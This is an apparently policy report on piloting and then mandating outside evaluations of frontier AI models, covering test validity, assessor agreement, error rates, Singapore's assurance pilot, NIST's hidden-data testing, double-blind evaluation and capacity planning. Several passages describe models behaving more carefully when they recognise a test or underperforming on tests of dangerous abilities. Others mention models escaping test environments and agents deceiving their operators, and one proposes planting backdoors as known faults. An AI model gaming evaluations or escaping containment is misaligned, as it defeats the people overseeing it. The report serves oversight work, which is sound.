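- **Repair.** The protection ends if the company misses the repair date it agreed with the agency, or releases the model knowing that the fault is still there.
- **Concealment.** The protection does not apply to a fault that the company left off its list, or to false statements, deleted records or a model altered for the test. The agency may use the trial's own evidence in such cases.
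- **Independent evidence.** The agency may act on evidence that it obtained from other sources. It keeps a dated record of what it knew before the company's report.
- **Immediate danger.** If a fault could cause serious harm before the company repairs it, the agency may warn the people at risk and use any existing power to stop the model's release or use.
- **Other authorities.** The agency shares the company's reports only with named bodies that have signed the same terms. It tells the company that it cannot prevent lawsuits by people who were harmed, or action by authorities that have not signed.

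Suppose an assessor discovers that a company's agents can escape their test environment, which the company didn't know. The company reports the fault within a week and repairs it by the agreed date, so it pays no fine. A second company has the same fault, but its head of safety received a memo about it four months before the trial, and the company left the fault off its list. The second company has no protection, and the agency can use the memo as evidence.

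The case is harder if an engineer noticed the fault and mentioned it to a colleague but never wrote it down. Under these terms, the fault does not count as known, and the company keeps its protection. A dishonest company could exploit this by discouraging written reports. But if the terms counted everything any employee had ever suspected, no large company could be sure its list was complete, and few would sign. The assessor can reduce the problem by interviewing engineers in private and checking whether the company has a working system for reporting faults. The agency could refuse protection to a company without one.

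## Checking that the evaluation itself works

An assessor with good access to a model and honest answers from the company's engineers can still reach the wrong conclusion if the test is poor. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The organiser of a trial should therefore collect data on the test as well as on the models. It needs to know whether the test captures the risk, whether repeated runs agree, whether different assessors agree, how often the test wrongly passes or fails a model, and what it costs.

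### Whether the test captures the risk

A test is valid if its score reflects what the regulator cares about. NIST's draft guidance asks evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). This is difficult because two tests with the same name can measure different things. *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), on a trial in Singapore, gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for how well an AI system's answer matches a source document. Some versions check that the document supports everything in the answer, while others check only that the document doesn't contradict it. An answer with an invented fact could fail the first check and pass the second.

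A test can also accurately measure something that is only loosely related to the risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. One aim was to find out how much a model could help a novice make something dangerous. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. But a correct answer helps a novice only if they can understand it and act on it. To measure that directly, an organiser would have to give some novices the model and others only ordinary reference material, then compare how far they got with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

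That experiment would be too slow and expensive to repeat for every model. An organiser could run it for four or five models and see whether those with higher test scores also gave novices more help. If they did, the cheap test would be a reasonable substitute.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier NIST pilot that tested AI applications at several levels. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and each application could undergo a test of the model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and a field test. An organiser can use a design like this to check whether problems found in the laboratory also appear in more ordinary use.

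Even a well-chosen test covers only a sample of what a model might do. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that the agency's statistical guidance distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider range of similar questions. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 70 per cent. If the questions are a random sample, its generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. A regulator usually needs to know the generalised accuracy, because criminals won't limit themselves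 to the questions on the test.

### Repeated runs and second assessors

AI models often give different answers when asked the same question again. To measure how much this affects scores, one assessor can run the same test ten times on the same version of a model, with the same settings, and report the spread.

The spread matters most near a threshold. The hacking test in the earlier example has 100 tasks and a threshold of 25. A model that can complete 30 per cent of such tasks should be above the threshold, but if each run uses a fresh set of 100 tasks, it will score below 25 about one time in nine. With 400 tasks and the same 25 per cent threshold, it would fall below the threshold about one time in eighty.

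A company could exploit this variation. If it took the 100-task test five times and submitted only its lowest score, it would have a 45 per cent chance of appearing to be below the threshold. The organiser should therefore record every attempt.

The organiser can check whether assessors agree by giving two of them the same system. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes did this in October and November 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the Singaporean team scored the model at 89.9 per cent on a set of primary-school maths problems, the British team at 94.8 and the American team at 96.4, although all three used the same basic method. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers. They found that they had set different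 limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions. The teams chose to put different amounts of effort into getting the model's best performance, and neither made a mistake. If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have exceeded it only in the American team's assessment. A test method therefore has to specify how much effort assessors put into the instructions, as well as which questions they ask.

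These conditions favoured agreement, because the questions had correct answers and the experts met every week. Two assessors would probably disagree more on questions that call for judgement. In a trial, the organiser should keep the two teams apart until both have submitted their findings, then bring them together to explain the differences. If they talk earlier, any agreement could be the result of negotiation, and the organiser won't know how often they would have disagreed.

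A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when nearly every model is safe. Two assessors who each flagged one model in ten at random would agree on 82 per cent of models (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both had passed them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

If the assessors agree on 90 per cent of models and chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A conversion rule that requires two teams to agree on nine models out of ten is therefore too easy to satisfy if most of the models are obviously safe. The organiser can make the rule more demanding by including models it knows are unsafe.

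### False passes and false alarms

A trial should count unsafe models that pass separately from safe models that fail. If 10 of 100 models are unsafe and a test is right 90 per cent of the time on both safe and unsafe models, it will on average pass one unsafe model and fail nine safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe models** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Safe models** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
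| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the flags are wrong, even though most people would call a test with these error rates 90 per cent accurate. A regulator that banned every flagged model would keep nine safe models off the market and still let one unsafe model through.

The proportion of wrong flags depends heavily on how many models are unsafe. If 50 of the 100 were unsafe, the same test would flag 45 unsafe models and 5 safe ones, so one flag in ten would be wrong. A trial that includes many models known to be unsafe will therefore make flags look more reliable than they will be under the law. The organiser should report the test's error rates on safe and unsafe models separately, then calculate what proportion of flags would be wrong among the models the law will cover.

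A second test can reduce the false alarms. If another test with the same error rates re-examines the 18 flagged models, it will on average flag about 8 of the 9 unsafe ones again and only about 1 of the 9 safe ones. But the expected number of unsafe models that go undetected rises from 1 to 1.9, because each now has two chances to pass. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the tests share a weakness, such as the same badly written instructions, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

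#### Planting known faults

To measure these error rates, the organiser needs systems whose condition it already knows. A team that takes no part in the assessment could plant faults by training a model to reveal confidential data in response to a certain phrase, switching off one of a model's filters, or deleting entries from a company's incident records. The assessors would then examine the faulty and clean systems without knowing which were which. The share of planted faults they overlook is the miss rate, and the share of clean systems they flag is the false-alarm rate. The faulty models should stay on the test servers, and the company should delete them afterwards.

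Even a perfect result on a small number of faults leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the assessors find all 17 faults that the organiser has planted. If their true miss rate is m, and each fault is independent of the others, the probability of missing none is (1 − m)¹⁷. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − m)¹⁷ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

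With all 17 faults found, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is about 16 per cent. A test that misses nearly one fault in six would still find all 17 about one time in twenty. If the assessors missed one of the 17, the upper limit would rise to about 25 per cent. To bring the limit down to 5 per cent, they would have to find 59 faults out of 59.

The faults also have to differ from one another. If the organiser planted the same hidden behaviour in 17 models and changed only the trigger phrase, an assessor who knew how to find that behaviour would find all of them, and one who didn't might find none. The calculation would then greatly overstate how much the organiser had learned. People can also plant only faults they have thought of, and the most worrying faults in a frontier model may be ones nobody has imagined, so the measured miss rate is likely to be lower than the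 real one. Including faults from past incidents would make the sample more realistic.

#### What reliable evidence costs

Better evidence about a test quickly becomes expensive. If it costs $20,000 to plant a fault and have an assessor look for it, 17 faults cost $340,000 and 59 cost nearly $1.2 million. An agency may decide to spend that much to check a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not to check a test of whether a chatbot is polite.

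Rare failures require especially large tests. In a guest article in the Singapore report, a founder of the testing company Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99 per cent confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01 per cent of the time. It would actually take around 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure even once is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The larger number strengthens his broader point that testers can't find rare failures by blindly trying prompts.

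If the organiser also records staff time and delays, a regulator can compare the full burden of longer tests with the consequences of the errors they would prevent.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's digital minister announced a pilot of outside testing for generative AI applications. IMDA, the government agency for digital technology and media, ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation. By May they had paired 17 organisations that deployed these applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, the United States and Taiwan.

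*Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from the digital ministry (MDDI), says the pilot would shape future standards, help a market for outside testing grow, and provide practical input to AI governance frameworks. The organisers did not promise a binding requirement if the pilot went well.

The pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a similar model that also handles images, audio or video.
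- It had to be in use or intended for use, not just a demonstration.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing, not a check of whether the company had followed the right procedures.
- Testers had to examine the whole application, not only the underlying model.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Sixteen of the applications were already in use, seven of them in trial versions or with a limited group of users. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff and five were for the public. Some participants chose their own partners, and the foundation matched others.

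#### From the hospital to the airport

Each organisation decided which risks mattered most to it. Most ranked accuracy first, followed by compliance with industry rules and the risk of harmful content. One company wanted to know whether its software for screening job candidates treated people differently by sex or race. A Malaysian company worried that its customer service chatbot might offend religious or racial sensitivities.

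Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended how often a patient should return for check-ups. The testing firm Softserve began by comparing the final output with a doctor's answer. It then added two intermediate checks. One compared the key facts the application extracted with those a doctor identified, and the other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether the recommendation followed. If a recommendation was wrong, Softserve could tell whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines.

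The hospital case also showed the danger of relying on general scores. A standard measure of summary quality might weight every fact in a report equally. A colonoscopy summary could then score well even if it got the number of polyps wrong, and that error might make it useless to the doctor.

Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval generated thousands of attempts to make it produce harmful content, while Guardrails AI simulated questions from many types of ordinary users. They also measured the false refusal rate, the share of rejected requests that the chatbot should have answered. Without this measure, a chatbot could easily pass a safety test by refusing almost everything.

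#### What the testers found difficult

Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Only five used standard benchmarks, because these couldn't show whether an application gave correct answers from a company's own documents. Testers instead wrote new questions, adapted historical records or had AI models generate unusual cases. Confidentiality was a problem in five projects, and testers in three struggled to get the same result twice.

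Most testers used a language model to judge the answers, since experts could not read thousands of them. People usually checked a sample of the model's judgements. PwC, a tester that sells tools of this kind, warned that a judge from the same family as the model it assessed might be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. A trial can check the judge by giving it answers that experts have already marked and counting its mistakes.

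Deciding what to test took so long that there was little time left for testing. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. These figures are useful to a company considering an outside test of a chatbot, but they are little help in estimating the work needed to assess a frontier developer.

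In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for common standards so that two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system. They also wanted an accreditation scheme for testing firms and cheaper ways to automate tests.

#### The testing guide and the sandbox

The organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025 and began consulting on a testing guide. The resulting guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026), draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The consultation draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. AI Verify Foundation's testing software gives an overall grade from A to E (*Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*), but the guide is voluntary, so even the lowest grade has no legal consequence.

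The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, continued to pair companies with testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, says each project lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. The sandbox doesn't offer regulatory approval. It has no end date, so it is closer to a permanent service than a voluntary trial. Applicants must add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know. This makes the case studies more interesting, but the sample will become less and less like the ordinary applications a rule would cover.

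#### What the pilot could not show

IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, and the organisers could still learn how testers had worked. But they could not calculate how many applications had failed or how often the tests had been wrong. Only two applications had more than one testing firm, and at the airport the two firms did different jobs, so the pilot could not measure whether testers agreed. The participants asked for consistent results based on their own experience, without a comparison of different testers' results.

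The pilot also set no pass mark, so a company could learn what share of its chatbot's answers were wrong but had no common standard for judging whether that share was too high. Perhaps no single standard could suit both a hospital and an airport.

The results don't transfer easily to frontier models, because the testers examined finished products with particular users and purposes. They could, for example, ask a doctor what a correct summary looked like. An assessor who wants to know whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack has no comparable set of intended uses to work from. Applying methods for testing models to finished products is also difficult. UK AISI reports a consensus in the international network of institutes that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but says the institutes haven't settled on how to do it. For a regulator of frontier AI,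 the most useful lesson from Singapore is probably that testers in a short trial can spend most of their time deciding what to measure.

### Testing on hidden data

In July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps test data on its own closed system so that companies can't train on it. Some participants supply original datasets that nobody else can obtain, and others submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data and publishes the scores with the names of the submitting organisations. AITE is separate from CAISI's assessments of frontier models, and its first three tests cover image analysis for science and public safety, not dangerous abilities.

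Entry is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules and whose model works with NIST's software. NIST (2026) plans four phases in its road map for the programme:

1. It accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, to improve its procedures for working with outsiders.
2. It accepts a small number and tries more types of task and evaluation technique.
3. It accepts a large number and works on handling the volume.
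4. It continues to add tests and models as needs change.

The road map gives no dates for these phases, which depend on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations want to take part. It also does not mention a later regulatory decision, so AITE is not a voluntary trial in the full sense. Starting with very few participants is still a good idea for a trial, because the organiser can correct its procedures before many companies have results to dispute.

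The first published scores cover one unnamed open-source model, submitted on 1 May 2026. The table gives NIST's 95 per cent intervals, which show how much each score might vary by chance. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | Number of trials | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the state of a quantum dot (a tiny structure that confines electrons) from a diagram | 641 | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
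| Checking whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | 0.5606 | 0.5492 to 0.5721 |
| Recognising a public safety event in three video frames | 3,000 | 0.0688 | 0.0309 to 0.104 |

The genetics score in NIST's *AITE Test Results* is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer would score 0.5, and the model did slightly worse. The interval makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Something in the images may have consistently misled the model, or the scoring software may have misread its answers, as happened in the three institutes' maths test. Outsiders can't tell which from the published score, and they can't inspect the hidden questions to find out.

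Testing only one model also can't show whether the tests can tell good models from bad ones. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that a model's performance on these tasks may differ from its performance on new ones, and says that its reports are not endorsements.

#### Hiding the questions from the company and the model from the assessor

AITE relies on companies trusting NIST with their models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a different arrangement, using a sealed area of a computer that neither side can look into. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the assessors' questions and the assessors could not see the model's parameters. The two assessors were AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety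 Institute, which used its own. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

This largely removes the need to expose either the test or the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier attempt in 2024, in which Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material, so neither had a secret at risk. OpenMined wrote the software for both attempts.

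The sealed area was on Google's own cloud service, and the assessors had to rely on a cryptographic check that it was running the agreed code. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's smaller ones. Long tests of agents that use many software tools could be harder to seal off. Hiding the questions from a company also prevents it from pointing out bad ones. An organiser could have an outside expert check a random sample of the questions before the test, then review any that produced surprising results.

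### Models that recognise a test

Hiding the questions stops a company from training on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. The names in a scenario may sound invented, or an opportunity to steal data may be suspiciously convenient. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would with real users, the assessor will overestimate its safety. A model might also do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. It may have learned in training to be cautious in such situations, without any plan to deceive.

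An organiser can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by writing the same requests in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary work. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests in the first version and 85 per cent in the second. The regulator should rely on the 85 per cent figure and treat the 13-point gap as a warning about any other result from obvious tests. The two versions must be equally difficult and dangerous, or the gap could have another cause.

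Many researchers have neglected this kind of comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a paper that criticises tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. The paper found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and it compared them with 1970s studies that exaggerated apes' ability to use sign language. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind agreed that most papers on scheming lacked basic rigour. His employer builds models that face such tests, but the criticism is fair, and a test without a control condition can miss scheming as easily as exaggerate it.

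Assessors can also read the model's unedited reasoning, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and look for remarks about being tested. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model isn't responding to signs of a test, because it may do so without mentioning them. As a stronger check, a separate team could train one model to behave well only when a request contains typical signs of a test, and the organiser could see whether the assessors notice. If they don't, they shouldn't claim that other models behave the same way in tests and in real use.

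### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The three institutes acknowledged that the maths and reading tests in their 2024 exercise were probably saturated. This did little harm, because they wanted to compare their procedures, but it would be a serious problem in a trial meant to measure how fast a risk was growing.

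If the answer key for a 100-question test has four wrong answers, a perfect model will probably score about 96, and a much weaker model might score 95. During an eighteen-month trial, the best score could rise from 40 to 95 in the first year and then barely move, and a legislator might conclude that progress had stopped.

Saturation matters less for a threshold near the bottom of the scale. If the threshold is 25 and every new model scores above 90, the regulator still knows that they have all crossed it. But it no longer knows how far beyond the threshold they are, or whether a newer model needs stronger safeguards than the last one.

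An organiser can prepare for more capable models by including tasks that no current model can complete and keeping harder ones in reserve. NIST intends to add more complex tasks to AITE as models improve. But scores on the old and new tests are not directly comparable. If a company's model scored 60 on the old test and its successor scores 45 on the new one, the successor may still be more capable.

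The organiser can connect the two scales by running both tests on the same models for a while. If models that score 60 on the old test usually score about 40 on the new one, then the successor's 45 is an improvement on the old 60. With only a few frontier models, this estimate will be rough. Including older and smaller models would help, because they provide more points on the scale and the organiser can often test them without asking permission.

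### Tests that can cause harm

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, an assessor has to let it try. Incidents in 2026 showed that models can break out of a test and attack real computer systems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that these incidents brought new scrutiny to evaluation practices. In a chemistry test, the model's answers may contain instructions that a criminal could use, so the assessor has to guard the results as carefully as the questions.

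A hacking test is safer when it runs on copies of the target systems, on a network with no connection to the outside world, but this can make the result less valid. A closed network may lack the websites, messages and ordinary mistakes that a hacker would use, so the model may seem less capable than it is. An artificial network is also easier to recognise as a test.

The organiser can reduce this conflict by increasing realism in stages. The model first attempts each task on the closed network. If it fails even with a great deal of help, there may be no need to go further. If it succeeds, the assessor has the main finding and can study the details on more realistic copies of the targets, without connecting the model to the internet. Only tasks that can't harm anyone, such as looking up public documents, would need a live connection, and the assessor could limit that connection to a short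 list of websites.

These precautions can fail, so the trial should test them too. Before the first real evaluation, a separate team of human hackers can try to get out of the test network. During each run, someone who is not responsible for finishing the evaluation should watch what the model does and have the power to stop the run. The organiser should count stopped runs as incomplete, not as passes or fails, and report how many there were. Otherwise an assessor who is behind schedule will have a reason to let a suspicious run continue.

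## Turning the trial into a binding requirement

By the end of a trial, the organiser should know how often the test is wrong, what it costs and which parts need repair. Turning this knowledge into a binding requirement takes six steps:

1. Publish the findings.
2. Revise the test method.
3. Set the threshold.
4. Confirm that there are enough assessors.
5. Choose which companies the rule will cover first.
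6. Fix the dates and penalties.

The order of the steps matters because most depend on the one before. Suppose an agency publishes the results of its trial of a hacking test with 100 tasks. Outside researchers notice that one of the two teams of assessors gave models fewer attempts at each task. The agency standardises the number of attempts, and the average score rises from 22 to 28. If it had already fixed the threshold at 25, the rule would cover models it was meant to exempt, even though no model had changed. For the same reason, France settled the method for RE2020 before it set the limits.

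The revised method also determines how many assessors the agency needs. If the extra attempts lengthen an evaluation from 20 days to 30, a team that could complete 18 a year can complete only 12. If there are too few teams to evaluate every model, the agency has to start with the most capable ones. The agency sets penalties last because they should reflect how reliable the test is. A ban on release would be hard to justify if half of the test's warnings were false.

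A company that wants to delay the rule could exploit this order by disputing the method for as long as possible. The agency can limit the delay by recruiting assessors while it revises the method and by keeping to the decision date in its conversion rule. It can also introduce the duty in two stages, with penalties for refusing an evaluation in the first year and for exceeding the threshold from the second.

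In the United States, an agency that changes a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law left this process out, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the proposal. Public consultation makes it harder for the companies with the most expertise to shape revisions privately, and it gives all companies notice of proposed changes.

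### When a trial has stalled

A trial has probably stalled if the organiser keeps extending it, has published no criteria for ending it, or can't say who will decide what happens next.

One extension can be reasonable. An organiser that has just repaired a test may need another six months to see whether two teams now agree. But it should be able to say what it will learn and which decision that will affect, because an extension "to gain more experience" could be renewed indefinitely.

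Missing criteria are harder to spot when a proposal appears to include some. Khan's critique quotes OpenAI's text, which would make government testing compulsory "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The provision gives no date and no measure of what is sufficient, so anyone able to keep CAISI underfunded could postpone the requirement indefinitely.

US federal testing of frontier models shows similar signs, because it has continued since 2024 with no official named to recommend a binding requirement. But Executive Order 14409 doesn't link the testing to any later decision, so "never became a trial" may be a fairer description than "stalled".

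Delay can also come after a law passes. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report. A legislature can guard against this by writing a simple default into the law that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline to produce a better one.

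### Singapore's label for home routers

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 to rate the security of internet-connected devices at several levels. Techgoondu's *In Singapore, cyber security labels on Wi-Fi routers, smart devices* (2020) reports that the Cyber Security Agency began with devices such as routers because they are widely used and are often the gateway to the rest of a home network. The article also raises the concern that if testing a router took months, the product could be out of date by the time it reached the shops.

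Part of the scheme soon became compulsory. From 13 April 2021, new home routers had to meet security requirements before going on sale, according to Nemko, a testing company. Households could keep their existing routers. The requirements included unique login details, a minimum password strength and automatic downloads of security patches. A router that met them also qualified for Level 1 of the label, according to IMDA, the agency that issued the requirements.

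The voluntary stage probably had little influence on this first rule. The label was at most about fifteen months old, and IMDA had developed the requirements by consulting industry and the public.

The label had more influence on the next rule. In March 2026 the government announced that it would raise the compulsory standard for routers to Level 2 by the end of 2027. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework* explains that Level 2 adds secure communications, secure storage of sensitive data and robust authentication. IMDA's technical specification uses the label's Level 2 provisions for home gateways as its baseline, so officials could borrow requirements from a working scheme.

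MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* says that 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026. This shows that manufacturers could use the scheme, but the total covers all device types and label levels. To predict how many routers would fail the new rule, the government would need to know how many routers on sale already met Level 2. Manufacturers that had sought the higher label would be an unreliable guide to the rest. The government based its decision on the threat from more sophisticated attacks, which it argued Level 1 could no longer protect against.

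Coverage has grown slowly. Atlantic Council's *Implementation for Singapore* (2022) called routers a wise starting point and urged the government to make Level 1 compulsory for more product types. Four years later, the Cyber Security Agency was still exploring a requirement for internet-connected cameras.

A similar argument supports applying binding AI requirements to frontier models first. Many other products depend on these models, so a fault in one model can affect many of them, much as an insecure router exposes every device behind it.

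Canada also made a piloted scheme compulsory when it required medical device makers to undergo a single audit designed to serve regulators in several countries. Such a pilot has to show both whether auditors can do the work and whether each regulator will accept the same report.

### How many evaluation teams a rule needs

Suppose a law requires a 30-day evaluation of every new frontier model, companies release 30 models a year, and each team evaluates one model at a time. The agency needs

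30 releases × 30 days = 900 team-days a year

900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 teams

It can't hire half a team, so it needs at least three, and even three would be stretched. If holidays and training leave each team available for 46 weeks a year, the three have 966 days between them, and evaluations take up 93 per cent of that time.

Companies also don't space their releases evenly. If releases came at random and every evaluation could start immediately, more than three evaluations would be under way about 24 per cent of the time, more than four about 10 per cent, and more than five about 4 per cent. An agency that wanted to start nearly every evaluation promptly would need five or six teams. Releases may cluster more than this, because a company often responds to a competitor's new model by releasing its own.

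The number of evaluations could also be much higher than the number of new models. If each of the 30 models had two later changes large enough to require another 30-day review, the agency would have 90 evaluations a year and need at least eight teams.

Teams may be expensive as well as scarce. If a team of ten specialists costs $4 million a year, three teams cost $12 million, which is more than the $10 million annual budget reported for the federal testing centre in 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. That would cover 25 such teams, though the centre would also have other work. Khan thinks the main difficulties at that level of funding would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more and covering the cost of secure computing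 facilities.

#### If the government misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that each review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing its model, but if the government did not finish the review in time, the company could release it. OpenAI's proposal has a similar deadline rule, although companies would not have to follow its evaluators' recommendations.

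Suppose five companies submit models in the same week and the agency has three teams. Three evaluations finish on day 30. The other two start then and finish on day 60. With a 30-day limit and no extension, those two companies could release their models before their evaluations began. The bill's extension, if the NSA could use it for this reason, would give the agency just enough time. But with seven submissions, the last evaluation would start on day 60, when the company would already be free to release the model.

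Khan concludes that such a requirement is only as binding as the evaluator's capacity allows, so it is weakest when the evaluator is busiest. A company with a worrying result in its own tests might choose a busy week to submit its model. Legislators who opposed the law could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget, without voting to repeal it.

Blocking release until the agency finishes would reverse these incentives. The agency would have less reason to hurry, and a company could lose a lot of money through no fault of its own. If a model would earn $5 million a day, waiting 30 days for a team to become available would cost the company $150 million.

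Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, and the American AI Security Act partly provides for one. An agency could reduce the remaining problem in three ways. It could require companies to give 60 days' notice of a submission, so that it could borrow staff for busy periods. It could run a short automated test on every model as it arrived and evaluate the most dangerous first. And if a company released a model because time had run out, the agency could continue its evaluation and require the company to fix any serious fault it found.

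Outside assessors could also help at busy times. Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Khan doubts that a large private industry of assessors is necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and government teams might be quicker to set up. An aide to Senate Democrats, quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), suggested that government experts could test whether a model helps to design weapons, while outside groups tested whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would leave fewer evaluations for people with clearances, who are probably the hardest to find.

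### The AI laws and bills in December 2026

No law or bill in the table follows a completed voluntary trial with published results. Each builds on something companies or governments were already doing voluntarily, but the evidence behind them varies.

| Route | Status | Voluntary practice it draws on | What is or would be compulsory | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Companies' safety frameworks | Duties for general-purpose models; signing the code is optional | Companies had already written frameworks |
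| **California's SB 53** | In force | Companies' safety frameworks | Publishing a framework, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents | The same; the law is also meant to produce evidence |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Companies' safety frameworks | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same, with little experience from California yet |
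| **Illinois's S.B. 315** | Passed, with audits from 2028 | Outside assessments at a company's invitation | A yearly independent audit | A small number of assessments |
| **American AI Security Act** | Introduced in November 2026 | Government testing before release | NSA review of covered models | Government evaluations, mostly without published results |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Introduced in July 2026; one sponsor is rewriting it | Safety frameworks and outside assessments | Published frameworks, audits, and licensed assessors for the largest developers | Existing frameworks and a small number of assessments |
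| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Shared privately with members of Congress | Companies' own tests, safety plans and outside assessments | Testing, public reports and regular outside reviews | Companies' experience of these practices |

#### State laws and the European code

CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. Compulsory outside evaluation was removed too, so California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside assessor.

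Companies' existing frameworks are good evidence that they can comply with these laws, but not that compliance prevents harm, because nobody has compared developers that have frameworks with similar developers that don't. SB 53 may supply some of the missing evidence, but Ziosi and her co-authors say California will first need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

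CSIS reports that the EU's rules cover more models than any current US state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Like SB 53, the Act doesn't require outside evaluation. Enforcement began only a few months ago, too recently to show how the duties work when a company resists them.

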